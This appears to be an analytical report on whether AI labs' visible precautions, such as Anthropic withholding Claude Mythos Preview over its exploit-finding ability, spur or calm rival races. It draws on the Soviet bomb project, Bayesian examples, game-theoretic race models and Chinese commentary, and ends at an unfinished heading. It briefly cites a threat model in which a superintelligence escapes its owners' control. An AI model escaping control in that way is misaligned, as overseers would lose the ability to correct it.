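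Accounts also differ on when Stalin learned of the British and American plans. The book review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* says Beria told him in early 1942. According to Zhang, Beria drafted a report for Stalin in March but did not send it until 6 October, after Stalin had approved a Soviet project.

Kaftanov seems to have mattered more than Beria in that decision. In the spring of 1942 he obtained a captured German notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb and passed the information to Stalin. In the autumn he received another letter suggesting the West was building a bomb, and began to take the question more seriously. (Zhang names the writer as G. N. Krylov, apparently a slip for G. N. Flerov.) Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Stalin signed it on 28 September.

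Flerov's letter to Stalin probably changed little. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A 1995 review of Holloway in The New York Review of Books doubted that it would have made a difference without the intelligence reports, and Igor Golovin, later Kurchatov's assistant, thought only that it may have played some role. *Bomb Geographies* credits the secret reports with changing the Kremlin's mind, while the Wilson Center, which publishes translated documents from the period, credits both the scientists and the spies. Flerov's clearest influence was on Kaftanov, but the German notebook influenced Kaftanov too.

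Some Soviet scientists wanted a bomb before anyone drew conclusions from the journals. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov urged the defence commissar to start a military nuclear programme, against the advice of leading scientists in Moscow (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

The project that Stalin approved in 1942 was small. Holloway estimates it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In August 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another. Of the four tests for a spiral, the case passes the first two because Flerov noticed the secrecy and found it threatening. It passes the third only weakly, because the Soviet Union might well have started the same small project without him.

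### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's model has some dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. The rival also thinks the laboratory would withhold the model 80% of the time if it had the capability, and 10% of the time if it didn't.

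Now imagine 100 such laboratories. Twenty have the capability, and 16 of those withhold their models. Eighty lack it, and 8 of those withhold theirs anyway. That makes 24 laboratories withholding, of which 16 have the capability, so the rival should raise its estimate from 20% to 67%. Written as a formula, with C for having the capability and W for withholding:

P(C given W) = P(W given C) × P(C) / [P(W given C) × P(C) + P(W given not C) × P(not C)]

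= 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

If laboratories without the capability withhold their models 60% of the time for the publicity, 48 of the 80 do so. The 16 dangerous models are then among 64 withheld ones, so the estimate rises only to 25%. The next table changes only this rate.

| How often a laboratory without the capability withholds | Chance it has the capability, if it withholds | Chance it has the capability, if it releases |
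|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 5% |
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

A precaution is therefore stronger evidence of capability when it comes from a laboratory known for honest caution than from one known for hype. So trust may not calm a race as some hope, because rivals will be most alarmed by warnings from the laboratories they believe.

A laboratory's reputation changes with experience. Suppose a rival thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be sober, withholding 10% of its harmless models, or publicity-seeking, withholding 60% of them. When the laboratory withholds a model, the rival should put the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at 36%. If the model turns out to be harmless, the rival should become 86% sure that the laboratory is publicity-seeking, and the next time the laboratory withholds a model, the rival's estimate for that model will rise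 only to 27%. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the laboratory's reputation does not change, because this example assumes that both types are equally likely to withhold a dangerous model. The laboratory can improve its reputation by releasing harmless models. One such release lowers the chance that it is publicity-seeking from 50% to 31%.

### "It is only marketing"

Critics who dismiss AI warnings as marketing are in effect making a claim about the 60%, because they think companies would issue warnings whether or not they had anything alarming. OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* makes the same accusation against Anthropic, which it calls a lobbying firm with a technological branch. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic argued that AI able to improve itself was coming sooner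 than expected, and the newsletter describes the post as marketing disguised as a political call to action. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly treats Amodei's account of Anthropic's support for safety laws as a message to investors that the company has a head start in complying with them.

Even if all this is true, a rival may still have reason to worry, because a company with a dangerous model has as much use for publicity as a company without one. Withholding a model gives the rival no evidence of capability only if laboratories without the capability would withhold just as often as laboratories with it, as in the last row of the table. Even if laboratories without it would withhold 60% of the time, the rival should raise its estimate a little.

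Rivals can also doubt a company's motives and still use its data. Another analysis from Fudan University reports figures from an Anthropic document, including that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own systems. It also notes that lines of code are not the same as productivity. This is a sensible way to read a source that has a stake in the matter, whether or not Anthropic is sincere.

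Even statements that are easy to make can be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that a threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to bluff. Similarly, a company that calls its own product dangerous may scare off customers and invite regulation, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate. This reasoning is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies because Anthropic has asked for more government oversight for years.

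### What the rival concludes about intent

A rival also wants to know what the developer would do with the capability, and the same precaution can move its belief about this in another direction. Suppose half of the developers with a dangerous model are cautious and want to prevent harm, while the other half are exploitative and want to keep the advantage for themselves or their government. Cautious developers withhold such a model 90% of the time, and exploitative ones withhold it 70% of the time because they would rather use it than sell it. The average is the 80% used earlier.

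When a developer withholds its model, a rival should think slightly better of its intentions, because the chance that the developer would exploit the capability if it had it falls from 50% to 44%. But the chance that the developer has the capability rises from 20% to 67%. The chance that it both has the capability and would exploit it therefore nearly triples, from 10% to 29%. If the developer has a reputation for hype, this combined chance rises only to 11%.

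Who gets access to a withheld model can be stronger evidence of the developer's intent than the decision to withhold it. Suppose an exploitative developer would give its own government and a few domestic companies access 90% of the time, and a cautious one 30% of the time. If the developer does this, the chance that it is exploitative rises from 44% to 70%. A cautious developer may have a good reason for doing so, such as letting defenders repair their software first, but a foreign rival sees only who got access.

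Foreign observers may also attribute a company's choices to its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Such readers would learn little about what the government would do from a safety policy that binds only the company.

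The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that even within one government, political leaders and intelligence services can reach different views of the same adversary, because perceptual biases and organisational interests affect which indicators they find credible. An intelligence analyst might focus on chip counts, for example, while a minister focuses on what the chief executive said about the minister's country.

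### Four kinds of costly signal

A developer that wants rivals to believe it is cautious can send a costly signal, an act that others believe because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal and applies them to AI. The four kinds differ in when the sender pays and whether it can avoid paying or earn some of the money back.

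| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Perhaps nobody will punish a broken promise |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities | The facilities may also help build stronger models |
| Instalment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | The sender can stop |
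| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later, depending on what it does | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | The sender may have wanted the benefits anyway |

A company that postpones a product also gives up possible customers for as long as it waits, as Anthropic did when it delayed the release of its first Claude model.

A costly precaution can show a developer's good intentions, but it can also be stronger evidence of capability than an inexpensive one. A laboratory might withhold a harmless model for a week to get attention, but it is much less likely to give up three months of sales. If the expense lowers the rate at which laboratories withhold harmless models from 60% to 10%, the probability that a rival assigns to the capability rises from 25% to 67%.

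The problem arises when the precaution depends on what the model can do. A laboratory that tests every model for the same thirty days reveals nothing about any particular one by doing so, because the delay is equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous. The practice can still be evidence that the laboratory is serious about safety, since it accepts a delay for every model. An unusual delay for one model is much stronger evidence that the laboratory has found something.

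Sacrifices are also limited as evidence of intent. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that if the prize is lasting dominance, an aggressive state might make almost any sacrifice to look harmless until it was ready to strike. A fine or a loss of reputation that seems severe today could look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Gaining so much power might also make a restrained government more aggressive. They are more hopeful when rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible or that the United States would want to use it, since smaller commitments may then be enough to prevent extreme reactions.

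CSET warns that a costly signal can also convey unintended meanings. American promises to build AI on democratic values may reassure some partners but offend others who do not share those values, and they expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy when it falls short.

### Better sources of information

A rival may learn far more about a laboratory from benchmarks, products, job advertisements and spies than from its safety measures. The Soviet case supports this objection, because Moscow could at most have inferred from the empty journals that there was a secret worth stealing. In 1941 the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly, though he later recalled wondering whether he should. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American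 weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design.

The objection is strongest once a capability is public. Anyone can test a released model, and its success shows competitors that the capability is achievable. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing a demonstrated capability tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A rival that is already 90% certain from benchmarks and products learns little from a precaution. The same withholding that raises a 20% estimate to 67% raises a 90% estimate only to 99%. Detailed test results in a system card also reduce what a precaution reveals, because a rival that trusts them already knows why the developer is worried.

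Rivals can learn less from public evidence about a model that outsiders have never used. A job advertisement may show what a laboratory is working on but not whether it has succeeded, and old benchmark scores describe old models. But a precaution gives rivals a clue to how people who have seen the new model judge it.

Better information is also useless to people who distrust it or never receive it. Beria had the MAUD report but suspected a trap. Zhang finds that the intelligence services kept almost all their nuclear reports to themselves, which left Soviet physicists reluctant to begin a project and made it harder for Stalin to decide. Flerov had no access to those reports but reached the right conclusion about Britain and the United States from published journals. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory today could likewise cite an American company's decision to withhold a model when asking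 for more money and chips, without seeing an intelligence report.

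## When fear makes a rival speed up: models of technology races

A rival that decides it has fallen behind can speed up, give up, offer a deal or try to damage the leader's programme. Richardson's equations can't predict which it will do, because they give each party a fixed rule for reacting to the other. Game theorists instead assume that each party does whatever serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

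### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that much of the later work refers back to. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
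4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum capability, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. When it is high, teams differ widely in skill, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

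Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4. It then scores 1.1, which the laggard could match only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could overtake it. The race therefore ends with a 60% chance of disaster.

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. The laggard could match the leader's score only by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, which would gain it nothing. It values a rival's success half as much as its own, so an 80% chance that the rival succeeds is worth as much to it as a 40% chance of succeeding itself. The risk of disaster falls to 20%.

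A leader that learns its rival is close will therefore take less care, and one that learns its rival is far behind will take more. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues found, ignorance is safest. They present their results as curves, and their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
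|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing has no reason to cut safety. Lowering its safety level by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% chance of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. A team that knows its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. With a capability of 0.6, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster if it wins.

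Part of the result reverses in the last row. When recklessness matters more than skill and enmity is moderate, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.

The model gives some support to the worry about publishing test results, because a system card that reveals a laboratory's true capability moves its rivals towards the right-hand column. It gives less support to the worry about precautions in general. Capabilities are fixed in the model, so a frightened team can cut safety but cannot buy more chips. The information teams receive is also complete and correct, and no team has to guess another's capability from how careful it is.

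### Distant laggards and frustrated ones

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning to use it safely. Two states gain knowledge over time, and each can see how much the other has. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount that again measures enmity.

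If the laggard's enmity is high and its inferior technology works well, it deploys at once and takes a risk that it could have avoided by catching up first. Otherwise, it waits until it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners far behind accept defeat but those a little closer can still win by cutting a corner. The leader may then hurry as well, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

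Whether a close race is dangerous thus depends on how hostile the parties are. If they are moderately hostile, danger rises as the laggard catches up, because it starts to compete, but if they are very hostile and the laggard is capable, danger falls, because the laggard no longer needs to take risks with safety. For example, if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would probably not sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

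Progress in safety can also make both sides bolder. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead, and use only the safer version if they draw level. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore speed up deployment. This is less of a problem at higher enmity, because the states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case any improvement in safety reduces the danger.

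These results suggest that a withheld model could either discourage a rival or provoke it. The rival may put its money elsewhere if the model shows that the leader is out of reach, but it may invest more in catching up if it sees a gap it could still close by taking risks. Chinese models are about three months behind on public tests, so the second case looks more relevant to AI in 2026.

The model cannot show how much harder the laggard would work, because in it knowledge grows at a fixed rate and research costs nothing. Stafford and colleagues expect that if laggards could quit the race, effort and corner-cutting would peak just before a laggard quit.

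### When expectations matter

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND reduced a race between two countries to one comparison. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks.

Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. So a country that accelerates while its rival keeps a normal pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c.

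For example, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The next table shows one country's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost.

| Its own pace | Its rival's pace | Payoff if the shared cost is 5 | Payoff if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 77 | 62 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 53 | 38 |
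| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65 | 50 |

With a shared cost of 5, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 65, although both would have got 70 at the normal pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With a shared cost of 20, the countries are in what game theorists call a coordination game. Each does best by copying its rival, so both keeping the normal pace is as stable as both accelerating.

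In the coordination game, a country has to estimate how likely its rival is to accelerate. With these numbers, it should keep to the normal pace if it puts that chance below 40%. The RAND payoffs give a general threshold of 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

A precaution that makes a rival expect acceleration can therefore do harm only if the rival was still holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was already accelerating. So it matters whether China is racing now. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. If they are right, American precautions could do more harm than they would if China were already going as fast as it could.

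A precaution can also change what a rival thinks is at stake. Suppose a rival concludes from a withheld model that the first AGI is worth 200 instead of 100. The gain from accelerating alone rises from 12 to 32, which exceeds the shared cost of 20, and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival instead concludes that the shared cost is 60, its threshold for accelerating rises from 40% to 80%.

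Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, countries earn returns from ordinary progress, and if one accelerates, its rival may never hold back again. If ordinary progress brings higher returns when both hold back, restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI looks distant, because a country that accelerates gives up many rounds of those returns. So a precaution that convinces a rival that AGI is near can weaken restraint even if it reveals nothing about who is ahead. The threat of retaliation works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

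The main assumptions are that both countries face the same payoffs and agree on what they are. The result can reverse if the second country to reach AGI does better than the first, for instance by learning from the first country's mistakes, because neither country then has much reason to hurry.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence belongs in the second column of that table. They start from what advocates of racing assume: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Winning is also worth much less than it seems, because a system that can defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its owner if it escapes control, and the few people who do control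 it could overthrow their own government.

They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Rousseau's stag hunt has the same structure. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is more than 89% sure that its rival is racing. Even imperfect inspections could keep a state's estimate below that level.

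In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it had put that chance at 5%, it would have waited. A misread precaution that raised the estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore be enough to start the race.

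Whether governments race depends mainly on how dangerous they believe a race to be. Katzke and Futerman show that anyone who accepts the full case for superintelligence ought to fear it, but officials can accept that the prize is large while doubting the danger. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that expects a large prize and a small danger is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about its rival will not slow it down. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that does so has no reason to race for it or to negotiate about it.

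### Attack instead of speed

A state that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. It could also steal the leader's work, which would reduce its need to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

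Some evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about a race to advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described it in 2024, drawing on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Without a treaty protecting their independence, they could see the leader's deployment of advanced AI as a threat to their existence.

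The games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Players risk nothing, and the designers' rules determine how much power advanced AI confers and whether an attack can work. The outcomes are therefore better evidence of what people do once they accept those premises than of whether the premises are true. A runner-up that attacks in such a game is also reacting to the leader's advantage rather than to a precaution.

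### When rivals can see restraint

Two works from 2026 come closer to the case of a visible precaution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and derives the 69 months from the model, assuming a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. The comparison is meant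 to illustrate the incentives, not to forecast timelines.

If one laboratory in a level race openly commits to doing less research, the others slow down a little if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what every surviving laboratory would have anyway, where N is the number of laboratories. If the prize is less than that, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with four, more than 8 times.

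This happens because one laboratory's restraint improves the odds for the rest. A laboratory that now expects a large prize has proportionally less to gain from going even faster. But in a crowded race, better odds also bring each remaining laboratory closer to an even chance of winning, where a head start matters most. When one of three laboratories slows fully to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down too, but by less. In Gan's model everyone knows everyone's abilities, so these responses don't come from misreading a rival.

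Gan also considers what happens when every laboratory has to devote more of its compute to safety. When that share rises from 5% to 25%, the racing laboratories increase their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, more safety leads to more speed, but here the extra speed cancels only part of the benefit.

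The other work is an experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people played a race over at least five rounds, and the analysis covered the choices of 338 players. The task resembles the game in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where precautions cost a team money and slow it down. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

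In the fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80%. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those in the lead.

This is encouraging for advocates of restraint because it suggests that people tend to match caution they can see. The evidence is tentative, though. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses run afterwards. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too. Most importantly, players knew for certain whether a choice was safe or unsafe, so they did not have to work out what a precaution meant.

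Newer work is also less favourable to secrecy than *Racing to the Precipice*. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to maintain a slower pace. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, among work on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. The disagreement probably reflects different kinds of race. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so they mainly use what they know to decide when to gamble. Firms trying to hold back for months need to see whether their rivals are doing the same.

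What becomes public also matters. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but gain none of that capability. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings also share the capability itself, so none can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. Real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. A system card is closer to Armstrong's case because it describes what a model can do without explaining how to build it.

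### When a precaution should change a rival's speed

Taken together, the models suggest that a visible precaution should make a rival speed up when:

- the rival has been holding back and has the chips, money and staff to go faster;
- the precaution makes it think that the prize is larger, that the decisive moment is nearer or that the other side is more likely to race;
- it is hostile enough to find losing almost as bad as a disaster;
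- it believes that it can still catch up, if necessary by taking risks.

The first condition is essential, as is some change of belief like those in the second. The last two conditions make a dangerous response more likely.

A precaution should make a rival slow down when it convinces the rival that haste endangers everyone and that the other side will keep its word. A rival may also slow down if it learns that it cannot catch up, though a state in that position might attack instead. One commercial laboratory's restraint can slow the others even if they learn nothing from it, provided that there are not too many competitors and the prize is large.

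A precaution should make no difference to a rival that is already going as fast as it can, or that would race whatever the other side did. It should also make no difference if the rival already knew everything the precaution could reveal, or if the precaution is too routine to reveal anything new.

The effect of a warning is hardest to predict when it makes AI look both more valuable and more dangerous. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 20, a country accelerates if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 40%. If a warning doubles the country's estimates of both the winner's prize and the shared cost, that threshold falls to 20%, making the country more willing to race. If the warning doubles the prize but triples the cost, the threshold rises to 47%, making the country slightly less willing.

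## A withheld model: Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This warning made AI look both more valuable and more dangerous. Chinese engineers, investors and officials all reacted, which makes this the clearest case so far of a rival interpreting an AI precaution.

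### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected the same ability to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use it safely. It therefore offered the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

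Anthropic's testers published their own account the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the previous Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so the testers withheld the details. For some of these flaws, they instead published a cryptographic fingerprint of a document containing the details. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April.

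Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for managing the risks of its models, did not require it to withhold Mythos. Anthropic chose to do so for this one model, and it had never before published a system card for a model without putting that model on general sale. Rivals should therefore treat the decision as more informative than a routine one.

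Outsiders soon had independent evidence for Anthropic's claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up over earlier ones, in a field where performance was already improving fast. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a usable attack.

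The announcement was also political. Anthropic listed China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a source of state-sponsored attacks. It argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and disclosed that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials.

### Chinese commentary in April

Chinese writers began explaining the decision to one another within a day. *Claude Mythos*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, translates a selection of their comments. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in China, and some people there call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views, though many programmers like it. ChinaTalk found a mood of "slightly-grudging esteem" and few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. In April, most Chinese technologists apparently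 did not think the company was withholding a harmless model for publicity.

Some Chinese commentators respected the caution. A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, argued that Anthropic had picked the most conservative way to present its most dangerous model, because publicity would make people strengthen their defences while open access might set off a catastrophe. An anonymous security researcher told X.PIN, another outlet, that it was sensible to let big companies check their own systems first. The researcher worried that attacks that had once taken skilled people months would become possible for almost anyone.

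Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, was less charitable. It imagined Amodei telling customers that evil nations are six months to a year behind, and that Mythos will protect any upright company that shares Anthropic's values and wires the payment. "Collecting protection money makes money too," the article said. It also argued that laboratories behind the leaders had come to assume that American companies would always sell their best models to the public. If that stopped, these laboratories could no longer distil those models, and would struggle even to find out how the best models solve problems.

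This argument makes restraint harder to distinguish from denial, because withholding a model cuts off rivals that were buying the leader's product and learning from it. A laboratory that loses this access has a practical reason to build up its own research, whether or not it fears the new model.

Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, read the launch as a pricing strategy as well as a safety measure. Once the free credits run out, partners pay $25 for each million tokens (small pieces of text) they send to Mythos and $125 for each million it produces. The account calculated that Mythos costs about 67% more than the previous best Claude model. In its view, Anthropic was telling customers exactly how strong its best model was while requiring them to become partners to use it.

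Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC gave the bleakest assessment. They expected Glasswing's members to improve their defences quickly while Chinese security companies, which had no access, fell further behind. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, so they had the same flaws but would have to find and repair them on their own.

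Part of that complaint is overstated. Anthropic reports flaws to the software's maintainers, and once they fix an open-source program, a Chinese hospital can install the new version like anyone else. But Chinese companies could not use Mythos to check their own software, and in April almost none of the flaws Anthropic had found were fixed. Chinese companies could therefore see that they were at a real disadvantage without misreading Anthropic's motives.

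The exclusion also raises a problem similar to that of missile defence. Glasswing protects its members' systems first, and the model that finds the flaws can also exploit them. If the American government could use it, the United States would have both safer networks and a better way to attack other countries' networks.

### A request in Singapore and anxiety in Beijing

A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The staff refused, and the White House National Security Council was alarmed when it heard. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

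China had an innocent reason to ask for the model, since it had the same software to repair as everyone else. Its intelligence services presumably wanted it too. American officials could not tell these motives apart, and Chinese officials were similarly unable to tell whether Anthropic had withheld the model to protect the world's software or America's advantage.

On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing the use of Mythos inside the federal government. The company was then in a bitter feud with the Pentagon, and other officials were trying to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. A Chinese analyst could cite the talks to argue that Anthropic was an arm of the American state, or the feud to argue that it was not. Still, who gets access to a withheld model is evidence of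 intent, and the US government was negotiating for access while China had none.

By late August, Bloomberg had reported, citing unnamed people, that officials in Beijing were worried about models such as Mythos. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, they thought such models could serve as an offensive weapon, and they questioned why Anthropic denied China access "for normal purposes". Both complaints follow from China's exclusion, even though it seems inconsistent to call a rival's model a weapon and also expect access to it. A government that cannot test a model has to plan for the worst, and it cannot use the model to protect itself.

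Officials were also drafting countermeasures against American AI companies. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that these might include sanctions or adding the companies to China's list of restricted entities. Beijing had no immediate plan to use the measures, which were meant for use if the United States acted first against Chinese AI companies. That seemed possible because in July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had floated sanctions on developers that stole intellectual property, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The countermeasures were therefore mainly a response to the threat of sanctions, and they would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

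The timing is a reason for some caution about the anxiety. President Xi Jinping was due in the United States on 24 September, and a government can benefit when its grievances reach reporters before a summit. The US government had also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newer models in June, so by August officials in Beijing were reacting to those restrictions as well as to Anthropic's own decision in April.

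### DeepSeek's money

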